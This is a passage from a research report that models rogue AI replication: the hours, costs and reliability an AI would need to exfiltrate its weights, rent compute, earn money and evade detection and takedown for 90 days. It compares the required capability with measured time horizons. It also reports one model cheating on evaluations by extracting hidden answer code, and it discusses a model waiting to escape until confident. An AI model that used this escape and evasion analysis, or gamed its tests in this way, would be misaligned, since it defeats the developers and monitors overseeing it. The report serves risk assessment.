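The central figure for getting the copy running is about 40 hours, 10 more than in the earlier illustration. It combines METR's 20 hours for a robust service with about 20 hours for moving the developer's software to unfamiliar machines. The low figure assumes that the software works almost unchanged and that the copy relies on a simple restart system.

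The 8,600 hours of freelance work are counted separately because many agents could share the 300 or so projects, which means the work adds far more to total labour than to the critical path. If the last step takes 50 hours, as in the illustration, the four steps after the theft take 160 hours without the freelance work and 8,760 with it. For a developer at SL3, where the theft takes about 1,800 hours, including the freelance work raises those four steps' share of total labour from 8% to 83%.

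## Staying undetected and surviving attempts to shut the copy down

Unlike the first five steps, staying hidden is never finished, because the people searching for the copy can keep searching, learn from what they find and bring in others. Doubling the hours spent on hiding wouldn't reliably double how long the copy lasts. This step therefore needs separate estimates of the weekly hours of upkeep and the chance that nobody stops the copy within 90 days.

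### A simple model of survival

The simplest model gives the copy the same risk every day. Suppose half of all such copies would last at least *m* days before someone found and stopped them. The chance that a particular copy lasts *t* days is then

```
S(t) = 2^(−t/m)
```

With a median *m* of 14 days, half the copies remain after two weeks, a quarter after four weeks and about 1% after 90 days. A copy has an even chance of reaching 90 days if the median is 90 days, which means a daily risk of about 0.8%. For a 90% chance, the daily risk has to be below 0.12%, or about 1 in 850. A copy that only needs to run for one day succeeds 95% of the time even with a 14-day median.

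The daily risk of exposure combines the risks from everyone who might notice the copy. Suppose the developer, the hosting company and the copy's paying clients each have a 0.3% chance of exposing it on any day. Over 90 days, the copy would have a 76% chance of evading any one of them, but only a 44% chance of evading all three.

### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Nobody has data on escaped AIs, but security companies publish the "dwell time" of human intruders, the number of days between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some espionage malware went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

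Using each figure as the median in the model gives very different chances of success:

| Median survival | Daily risk | Chance of 30 days | Chance of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 4.8% | 23% | 1% |
| 122 days (spies and false employees) | 0.6% | 84% | 60% |
| 400 days (the most persistent malware) | 0.2% | 95% | 86% |

The 122-day figure is probably the better comparison. Many criminals don't want to stay hidden for long, and a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment. An escaped copy would try to keep working unnoticed, like a spy or a false employee. The false employee is an especially close match because they also earn money online while pretending to be someone else.

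Dwell times are biased in both directions. They leave out intrusions that nobody ever detected, so the true medians are longer. But most of the victims weren't looking for a particular intruder, whereas a developer that knew someone had taken its most valuable file would search hard. A copy on rented machines is also a paying customer, so it doesn't have to hide its presence from the machines' owner as an intruder does.

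Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, so outsiders supplied it in almost half.

### When the daily risk isn't constant

A single constant detection rate for all intruders fits Mandiant's numbers badly. At a rate that gives a median stay of 14 days, only about 1 in 420 intruders would last 122 days, yet half of the detected spies lasted at least that long. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to a subset of intruders who stay much longer.

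Such a mixture makes long survival more likely than the overall median implies. Suppose 80% of copies have a median survival time of 10 days and the other 20% have a median of 122 days. The overall median is still about 14 days, but 12% of copies survive for 90 days, compared with 1% if every copy had the same 14-day median. Someone who knows only the overall median could therefore underestimate the chance of surviving 90 days by a factor of ten.

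The risk also changes when the developer learns of the theft. If a copy's daily risk is 0.5% before a search begins and 5% afterwards, it has a 64% chance of lasting 90 days with no search. If a search begins on day 14, the chance is about 2%. The date on which the developer notices may therefore matter more than anything the copy does afterwards. Kutscher advises companies to keep their logs for much longer than the usual 90 days, because otherwise they may be unable to tell how a long-hidden intruder got in. For an AI developer, the same records might be the best clue to where the weights went.

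Assuming a constant risk per copy is also misleading when one discovery exposes every copy. In that case, a second copy protects against a broken machine but can make a takedown more likely. If two copies each have a median survival time of 122 days and investigators have to find them separately, there is an 84% chance that at least one lasts 90 days. If finding either one leads to the other, both have to stay hidden, and the chance falls to 36%. With eight copies linked this way, the median time to the first discovery is only 15 days.

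### What happened to criminal networks

Dwell times cover only the period before detection. Criminal services that police have tried to shut down help show what happens afterward.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a campaign against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day. Police seized 13 more in May 2023, and all returned, after a median of two days. The returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators gave up. But the campaign affected the worldwide volume of attacks for six weeks at most.

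Lumma, a service that rents out password-stealing software, shows how quickly both the authorities and the operators can move. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation* reports that the government seized two of Lumma's web addresses on 19 May 2025. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after. Microsoft separately acted against 2,300 more addresses. Even so, Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the operators were rebuilding within weeks and that activity returned to its usual level over June and July.

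Danabot, which began as software for stealing from bank accounts, took longer to recover. An international police operation disrupted it in May 2025, and a new version appeared six months later (Paganini, 2025, *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*).

Two takedowns in 2026 are too recent to judge. On 31 August, investigators disrupted Sality, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that take orders from a criminal. They cut more than 15,000 computers off from the operator, who remains at large (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). In November, the US Department of Justice announced that the authorities had removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers (*Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026).

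| Network | Time in operation before the takedown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service sites | Varied | Most returned within days, with far fewer visitors |
| Lumma | About two and a half years | Back to usual activity in about two months |
| Danabot | About seven years | New version after six months |
| Sality | At least 23 years | Unknown |
| Gootloader | About eight years | Unknown |

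The long times in the middle column are weak evidence of a typical network's chances of surviving. A botnet shut down in its first week rarely makes the news, so the famous cases are mostly ones that had already lasted for years. The recovery times are better evidence, particularly those from Vu and colleagues, who followed every site in each wave.

### What carries over to a very large model

Criminal services recover quickly because a takedown usually removes something cheap, such as a web address that costs a few dollars, and the person who knows how to rebuild the service has not been arrested. Lumma's developer said that the authorities had twice erased the disks of the service's main server, including the backups, but the developer could start again.

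An escaped copy has no separate operator, so after a hosting company switches off its machines, it can come back only if another copy is still running or a human accomplice restarts it. It then needs suitable chips again, which cost about $15,000 for the first week, and the 2 terabytes of weights to load onto them. So a copy could return within a day or two, as the denial-of-service sites did, only if it had prepared extensively and had money to spare.

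The size of the computers it needs also limits where a copy can hide. Sality ran on thousands of ordinary infected machines without their owners' knowledge. The reference model needs data-centre machines, whose owners nearly always keep track of them. Investigators could ask for help from the companies that rent out these machines, instead of searching millions of home computers.

The copy would also need more money than Sality's operator. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that helped disrupt Sality, estimated that the operator had stolen at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency with software that had been the botnet's main payload for about eight years. That would pay the reference copy's rent for 71 days. A criminal with low costs can stay small and avoid attention for decades, but a copy that owes $2,100 a day has to keep earning, which means dealing with people who might report it.

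Many customers rent these chips to run language models, so that activity alone doesn't reveal the copy.

### Who could stop it, and how fast

The developer can act fastest on its own computers, but it can't directly shut down a copy running elsewhere. To help stop that copy, it can provide information, such as when the theft happened, where the data went and how the model tends to behave. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and that developers and governments improve coordination between countries.

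A hosting company can switch off a rented machine in minutes. The delay comes from having to identify the company and persuade it to act. A cooperative company might take a few hours to act on clear evidence, but one that ignores foreign requests might never act. The developer of the Lumma malware said that its main server was in a country where police could not seize it.

Governments can compel companies on their own territory and ask other governments for help. They act quickly when they have prepared, as in the second Lumma seizure, which came one day after the operators announced their new addresses. But preparation is slow. Before the December 2022 seizures, researchers working with the police monitored the denial-of-service sites every week, and investigators made test purchases. The next wave of seizures came almost five months later. A government starting from nothing would plausibly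 need weeks or months to find a single copy, unless the developer could identify the host.

These delays add up to less than 90 days if everyone involved acts promptly. Suppose the developer notices the theft after two weeks, investigators take another week to identify the hosting company, and the company takes two days to respond. The copy would be shut down on day 23. It would last 90 days only if at least one of these steps took much longer or failed.

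### RAND's simulated crisis

A government also has to recognise what it is dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Current and former US officials, along with analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

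The script fixed that week in advance, so it doesn't measure how long attribution takes. The exercises are more informative about why attribution matters. Participants favoured a forceful response if China had launched the attack, but rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

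Participants also thought that the US government had little ability to shut down the affected robots, vehicles and infrastructure, and would depend on companies for access and expertise. They said the country had no worked-out plan for finding compromised systems and turning them off.

The reference copy kills nobody and may look like a small business, so a government has less reason to investigate it. But a developer that has detected the theft already knows it is looking for an AI, which removes most of the attribution problem.

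### Extreme options

If an AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider much more drastic action. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and finds serious problems with all of them.

Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The explosions could wreck the power grid that people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might take them for the start of a war.

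Shutting down the internet is difficult because it has few central points of failure. One approach is to stop the largest network operators from directing traffic, but the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are abroad. Another is to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States, but stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the system at all. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

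The third option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the rogue AI and delete it. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too limited to win, and one with more freedom might itself escape control. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI has to make do with whatever computers it can get.

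Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had already spread around the world, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. This conclusion has little bearing on the reference case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. A single copy on a few machines is such a target. His conclusion applies to the growing population of copies, which is hard to stop because authorities must reach every copy before it spreads again.

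### The last row of the estimate

Upkeep might take a professional about 52 hours over 13 weeks, or 4 hours a week. Small recurring jobs, such as checking the machines, paying bills and answering messages from sellers, might take two hours a week, or about 26 hours in total. Two machine failures at three hours each add 6 hours. Having to change machines once, for example because a seller ends the rental, adds about 20 hours, half for finding new ones and half for reinstalling the model.

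The low estimate of 1 hour a week assumes that little goes wrong. The high estimate of 20 hours a week allows for repeated moves and long disputes with sellers or clients. As a rough check, CrowdStrike thought Sality's known earnings could support one criminal with minimal overheads, which suggests that an illegal network can run for years on no more than one person's work. None of these figures includes the freelance work needed to pay the rent.

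The chance of lasting 90 days is a separate judgement. The optimistic estimate is 60%, based on a median survival time of 122 days, and the pessimistic estimate is 1%, based on a median of 14 days. The central estimate is 25%, based on a median of 45 days. That median is a little over a third of the figure for spies and false employees, because a developer at SL2 would probably discover the theft and start looking for the copy.

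| Step | Expert hours | Elapsed time | Can the AI try again after failing? | Chance of lasting 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it running undetected | 13 / 50 / 260 | 90 days | After a crash, yes; after discovery, probably not | 1% / 25% / 60% |

A copy that needs little upkeep probably has a better chance of success than one that needs 20 hours of attention a week, because it has fewer dealings with people who might expose it. The low figure for hours therefore shouldn't be paired with the low chance of success.

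## Combining the steps into a total time and a required reliability

A professional who carried out all six steps of the reference case, against a developer at SL2, would work for about 210 hours, or a little over five weeks. The full estimate looks like this, with low, central and high values:

| Step | Expert hours | Elapsed time | Can the AI try again after failing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | 8 / 40 / 200 | 1 day / 1 week / 5 weeks | Sometimes; some failures would raise an alarm |
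| Move them out | 2 / 10 / 40 | 3 hours / 3 days / 6 months | Probably not |
| Obtain money | 15 / 60 / 300 | 3 days / 3 weeks / 4 months | Usually |
| Obtain computers | 2 / 10 / 60 | 1 day / 1 week / 2 months | Usually |
| Get the copy running | 8 / 40 / 150 | 1 day / 1 week / 1 month | Yes |
| Keep it running undetected | 13 / 50 / 260 | 90 days | After a crash, yes; after discovery, probably not |
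| **Total labour** | 48 / 210 / 1,010 | | |
| **Critical path** | 40 / 170 / 810 | 95 days / 18 weeks / 16 months | |

As in the earlier illustration, the total time depends on how long it takes to get money and computers, not on how long it takes to reach the weights. In the central case, getting money and computers takes four weeks of elapsed time, the transfer takes three days and installation takes a week, so the copy doesn't start running until day 38, when the 90 days begin. For the first four weeks, the model is still working on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch it.

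These totals leave out the 8,600 or so hours of routine freelance work that the copy might need to pay its rent.

The total of 210 hours is probably too low, even if every row is right. Each central figure is a median, and adding medians tends to underestimate the total when steps can run over by much more than they can run under. The first step, for example, can take 160 hours longer than its median but at most about 32 hours less. Suppose each range covers 80% of outcomes, and each step's time varies independently and by a multiple of its median, as human timings tend to. The median total is then roughly 340 hours, and there is an 80% chance that the total falls between about 150 and 800. The calculations below still use the row figures because they are easier to check, but 340 hours is the better single estimate for the whole operation.

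### One security level down and one up

Replacing the first two steps with the earlier figures for SL1 and SL3 gives these totals:

| Security level | Low | Central | High | Central critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 41 | 168 | 802 | About 165 |
| SL2 (reference case) | 48 | 210 | 1,010 | 170 |
| SL3 | 198 | 1,960 | 19,770 | 270 to 1,890 |

The critical paths at SL1 and SL2 are almost the same. At both levels, a team could reach the weights while still waiting for money and computers, so making the weights somewhat harder to reach adds labour but no delay.

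At SL3 the theft becomes the slower branch, and the length of the critical path depends on how much of the theft can be done in parallel. If ten workers could split its 1,800 hours evenly, each would work 180 hours, and installation and upkeep would bring the critical path to 270 hours. If the work could not be split at all, the critical path would be 1,890 hours, and the theft alone would take one person 45 weeks. The actual figure is presumably between these two, but there is no published evidence of where.

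### Multiplying the chances

If an AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the six steps, given that it completed the earlier ones, its chance of completing all six is about 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). To have a 90% chance overall, it needs about a 98.3% chance on each step, which is the sixth root of 0.9.

These percentages describe how reliably the AI does its work. Whether anyone finds the copy depends largely on other people, and in the central estimate the copy has only a 25% chance of lasting 90 days. An AI that did all the work with 90% reliability would therefore succeed about 22% of the time, or 15% if there is also a one-in-three chance that no route to the weights exists.

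Multiplying average success rates can also give the wrong answer. If there are two equally likely kinds of AI, one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time and one that succeeds 81% of the time, the average is 90% for every step. Multiplying that average over six steps gives a 53% chance of completing them all, but the actual chance is 61%. An AI that has completed the early steps is more likely to be the capable kind, so it is more likely than average to succeed at the later ones.

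### Steps the AI can retry

When tries are independent and failures do no harm, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

where *p* is the chance of success on one try. At 90% per try, two tries give 99%. At 50%, it takes six tries to get past 98.3%. An AI that is mediocre at opening accounts or installing software could therefore still be dependable at obtaining computers or getting the copy running, if it has time. It would pay in labour, since a worker who succeeds half the time needs two tries on average, and a 40-hour step becomes an 80-hour one if every failure uses up the full time.

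Being able to retry some steps only slightly lowers the reliability the AI needs on the others. If it could retry the money, computer and installation steps until each succeeded, it would still need a 96.5% chance of success on each of the remaining three to have a 90% chance overall.

### When a failure can raise the alarm

On the way to the weights, some failures go unnoticed and others end the operation. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and triggers a fatal alarm with probability *a*, an AI that keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

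```
p / (p + a)
```

For example, an AI that succeeds on half its tries and raises an alarm on 10% of them eventually gets through in 83% of cases. If it raises an alarm on 40% of tries, it gets through in 56% of cases. To reach 98.3% with a 50% chance per try, it would have to raise an alarm in fewer than about 1 in 110 tries. For the transfer, nearly every failure is likely to be noticeable, so *a* is close to 1 − *p*, the formula gives roughly *p*, and retrying adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

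Running many copies at once makes an alarm more likely. If ten copies of the AI with the 10% alarm rate each make an attempt, and one alarm is enough to stop them all, there is only a 35% chance that none of them raises it. A single copy trying repeatedly has an 83% chance of avoiding an alarm, because it stops as soon as it succeeds.

### Copies of one model fail together

The retry formula assumes that tries are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and so tend to have the same blind spots. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its runs on the mixed third, its average would be 50%, but retrying could raise its success rate to at most 67%, because it would still fail the third it always failed.

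The correlation could also be much weaker. In one of the alternative models it tried out in March 2026, METR let a model's true success rate vary moderately between tasks of the same length, which gives a correlation of 0.1 between attempts. The table applies both patterns to an AI that succeeds half the time:

| Tries | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | Pattern like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
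| 2 | 75% | 73% | 58% |
| 6 | 98% | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 67% |

GPT-5's pattern comes from actual runs, so it deserves more weight than the 0.1, which was a modelling choice. But METR starts every run with no memory of the others. An agent that remembers why its last try failed can do something different next time, and if one cloud company rejects its application, it can apply to another. So the right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for obtaining computers. It seems about right for a team of identical agents that all misunderstand the same piece of software.

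### From reliability to a time horizon

Researchers mostly report 50% time horizons, so anyone making this estimate has to work out what 50% horizon corresponds to 98.3% reliability on a step of a given length. The answer depends on how an AI's success rate changes with task length.

METR's curve needs two known points. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30. Those fix the slope *β*, and the slope fixes everything else:

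```
β = ln(4) / ln(162/30) = 0.822

horizon / step length = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)
                      = (0.9826 / 0.0174)^(1/0.822)
                      ≈ 135
```

So the 50% horizon has to be about 135 times the length of the step. The 10-hour transfer would require a horizon of 1,350 hours, or about eight months of full-time work.

A simpler curve comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, who proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as with a radioactive substance. If an agent has an even chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a one-in-four chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This is what one would expect if a long task were a string of small ones, any of which could sink the whole. The conversion is

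```
horizon / step length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)
                      = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9826)
                      ≈ 40
```

and the transfer needs a horizon of about 395 hours.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did not fit as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, although mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

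Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting a reanalysis of METR's data in which every model's failure rate fell as the task went on. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* for how the rate changes. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and the fitted values for AI agents cluster around 0.6. The conversion factor is then 39.5 raised to the power 1/0.6, or about 460. For a given 50% horizon, an AI with a falling failure rate is more likely to succeed at tasks longer than its horizon than one with a constant rate, but less likely to succeed at shorter tasks, because more of its failures come early.

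| Reliability needed | Constant rate | METR's curve | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| 98.3% | 40 | 135 | 460 |
| 99% | 69 | 270 | 1,200 |

At 80% the three curves differ by a factor of about two, and at 98.3% by more than ten.

### What the whole operation requires

Requiring 98.3% on every step is a simplification. An AI with a given horizon will be more reliable on the 10-hour steps than on the 60-hour one, and the product is all that matters. The table finds the single 50% horizon at which the six chances multiply to the target, counting each step as one indivisible task with no retries:

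| Chance that all six steps' work succeeds | Equal chance per step | Horizon needed, constant rate | Horizon needed, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 63 hours | 80 hours |
| 50% | 89% | 210 hours | 430 hours |
| 90% | 98.3% | 1,400 hours | 4,600 hours |

If the AI can retry money, computers and installation until they work, the last row falls to about 660 and 1,900 hours.

The relevant row of the table depends on the question. A model that wanted to escape and expected to be retrained after a failed attempt might wait until it was confident of success, so the rows near the bottom would apply. A developer deciding how much to worry should use the top rows, because even a 10% chance of losing control of a frontier model is unacceptable. Much of the disagreement about whether some AI "could" escape may come from people assuming different chances of success.

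### Why nobody has tested these curves

According to METR's curve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max should be 98.3% reliable on tasks of about 72 seconds. If we assume a constant failure rate instead, that length is about four minutes. No existing set of tasks can test either estimate. METR's suite in March 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not have established that any AI had a horizon of 1,350 hours. The factor of 135 takes a slope fitted mostly to tasks of minutes and hours and applies it to tasks of months.

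The slope isn't stable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a factor of nearly 900. METR suspects that this curve is too shallow, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole fit. After a rough correction for errors in the human timings, the two horizons become 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, and the factor falls to about 190. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The corrected figures from this version imply a factor of about 120 for Opus 4.6, which gives some support to 135, but only for METR's tasks.

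Even the 80% horizons are in dispute. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For one recent model, the post's method gave an 80% horizon of 5 minutes for a task picked at random, compared with METR's 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their curve already accounts for most of this variation, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Given this much disagreement at 80%, a figure for 98.3% can't be trusted to much better than an order of magnitude.

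The true factor may be well below 135 for steps of 10 hours or more, because a slope fitted across the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is probably too shallow for steps that long. The factor could also be larger, because AIs may make some random errors however long their horizon. One of METR's variants caps success at 99.5%, inspired by research on how often people fail trivial tasks. If the transfer consisted of twenty small jobs, each with a 99.5% chance of success, and the AI couldn't correct its errors, it would complete the transfer only 90% of the time.

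For planning, a factor of around 100 for 98.3% reliability seems reasonable, with anything from 40 to 500 plausible.

### Which assumptions move the total most

Changing one assumption at a time, starting from 210 hours of labour and a critical path of 170, gives:

| Change | Total labour | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| Honest freelance work pays the rent | 8,810 | Little change |
| The developer is at SL3 | 1,960 | 270 to 1,890 |
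| Obtaining money takes its high value | 450 | 410 |
| Upkeep takes its high value | 420 | 380 |
| Reaching the weights takes its high value | 370 | 300 |
| Getting the copy running takes its high value | 320 | 280 |
| The developer is at SL1 | 168 | About 165 |
| The copy only has to run for one day | 140 | 100 |

The last row leaves out the upkeep and the 20 hours for making the service robust but keeps the full 60 hours for money, so its total may still be too high.

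How the copy pays its rent has the largest effect on labour, but it matters much less for an AI than for a person, because many agents can share the projects. The developer's security level is the only assumption in the table that could multiply both columns by ten. An estimator's time is therefore much better spent finding out whether the developer is nearer SL2 or SL3 than whether moving the files takes 10 hours or 40.

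The required time horizon is even more sensitive. On METR's curve, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% increases the required horizon from 80 hours to 4,600, a factor of almost 60, even though each step takes the same number of hours.

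## Comparing the estimate with the measured abilities of AI agents

On METR's curve, an AI needs a 50% time horizon of about 80 hours for a 10% chance of completing the work of all six steps, and about 4,600 hours for a 90% chance. The longest horizon measured as of late 2026 is about 40 hours, which would have to double once to reach the first figure and almost seven times to reach the second. But that measurement comes mainly from well-defined software tasks, and parts of an escape are very different from those tasks.

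### The latest time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. According to METR, it doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

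Two other organisations, AISI and the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, apply the same method to hacking. Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Measure | Recent level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, 50% | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.6 months |
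| METR, software, 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 4.2 months since late 2024, by AISI's calculation |
| AISI, cyber, 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5); too high to measure well for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026 |
| Lyptus, cyber, 50% | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The 80% horizon of GPT-6 Astra is probably between 4 and 10 hours. In late 2025 METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth as long.

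The doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The trend would be wrong if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had. AISI's cyber trend is similarly stable. Its February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, although Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend by a wide margin.

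### Why long horizons are hard to measure

A tester can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only by including tasks that the model often fails. METR's suite before the November update had no task longer than 30 hours, so it had fewer and fewer tasks that strong models often failed. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

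METR (2026) ran into a second problem in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
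|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, counting cheating as success rather than failure had only raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. But a success achieved by cheating is little evidence that a model could complete the later steps of an escape, such as getting the money for a copy's rent, where there is no answer key to find.

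AISI reached a similar limit. Its longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Six tasks are too few to establish the reliability a one-shot step requires, even if a model solves all of them. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving six picked at random. To show 98.3% reliability to the same standard, a model would have to solve about 170 varied tasks without a failure.

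The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to this comparison. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its cyber tasks and has only a few timings for the longest six. METR also has few human timings for its longest tasks. A handful of tasks can therefore change a result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

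### METR's 20-hour judgement

In November 2025, METR directly linked time horizons to rogue replication. It estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months if the trend continued. It resampled its data many times, projected each sample forward and took the 97.5th percentile, which gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would give less than 20 hours.

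METR judged that even this level was below what a model would need to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication. The reference estimate mostly supports that judgment. On METR's curve, an AI with a 20-hour horizon would complete the work of all six steps about 0.5% of the time. The support is weaker if the AI could retry the money, computer and installation steps until they worked, because its success rate would then rise to about 7%.

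The judgement offered reassurance about models below 20 hours, but it doesn't imply that newer models above that level can manage rogue replication, so the level that would be enough is still unknown.

One possible answer is a month. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a post sceptical of extrapolating the trend, METR has suggested that an AI might need a horizon of one month to cause catastrophic harm to society, and tens of hours to automate much of AI research. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, and in 2025 they projected that AI would reach that horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around mid-2027. I would treat that date as an illustration of how sensitive such forecasts are to the doubling time, since the post may be right that the trend won't hold.

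METR's recent assessments rely less on the time horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also focused on testing capability rather than alignment, because it thought that current models' limited capability did more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

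METR took the same view in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

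A safety argument based on limited capability must be updated often. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.6 between July and December. The remark about monitoring is also relevant, because the estimate for the first two steps assumes that alarms are a serious danger to the AI, and weaker monitoring means fewer alarms during the theft.

### How company policies have treated replication

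Developers once planned to base decisions on this kind of capability, and Air and colleagues trace how those thresholds disappeared. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 protections. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, moved replication from its tracked categories to its research categories in version 2, so it no longer holds up a release.

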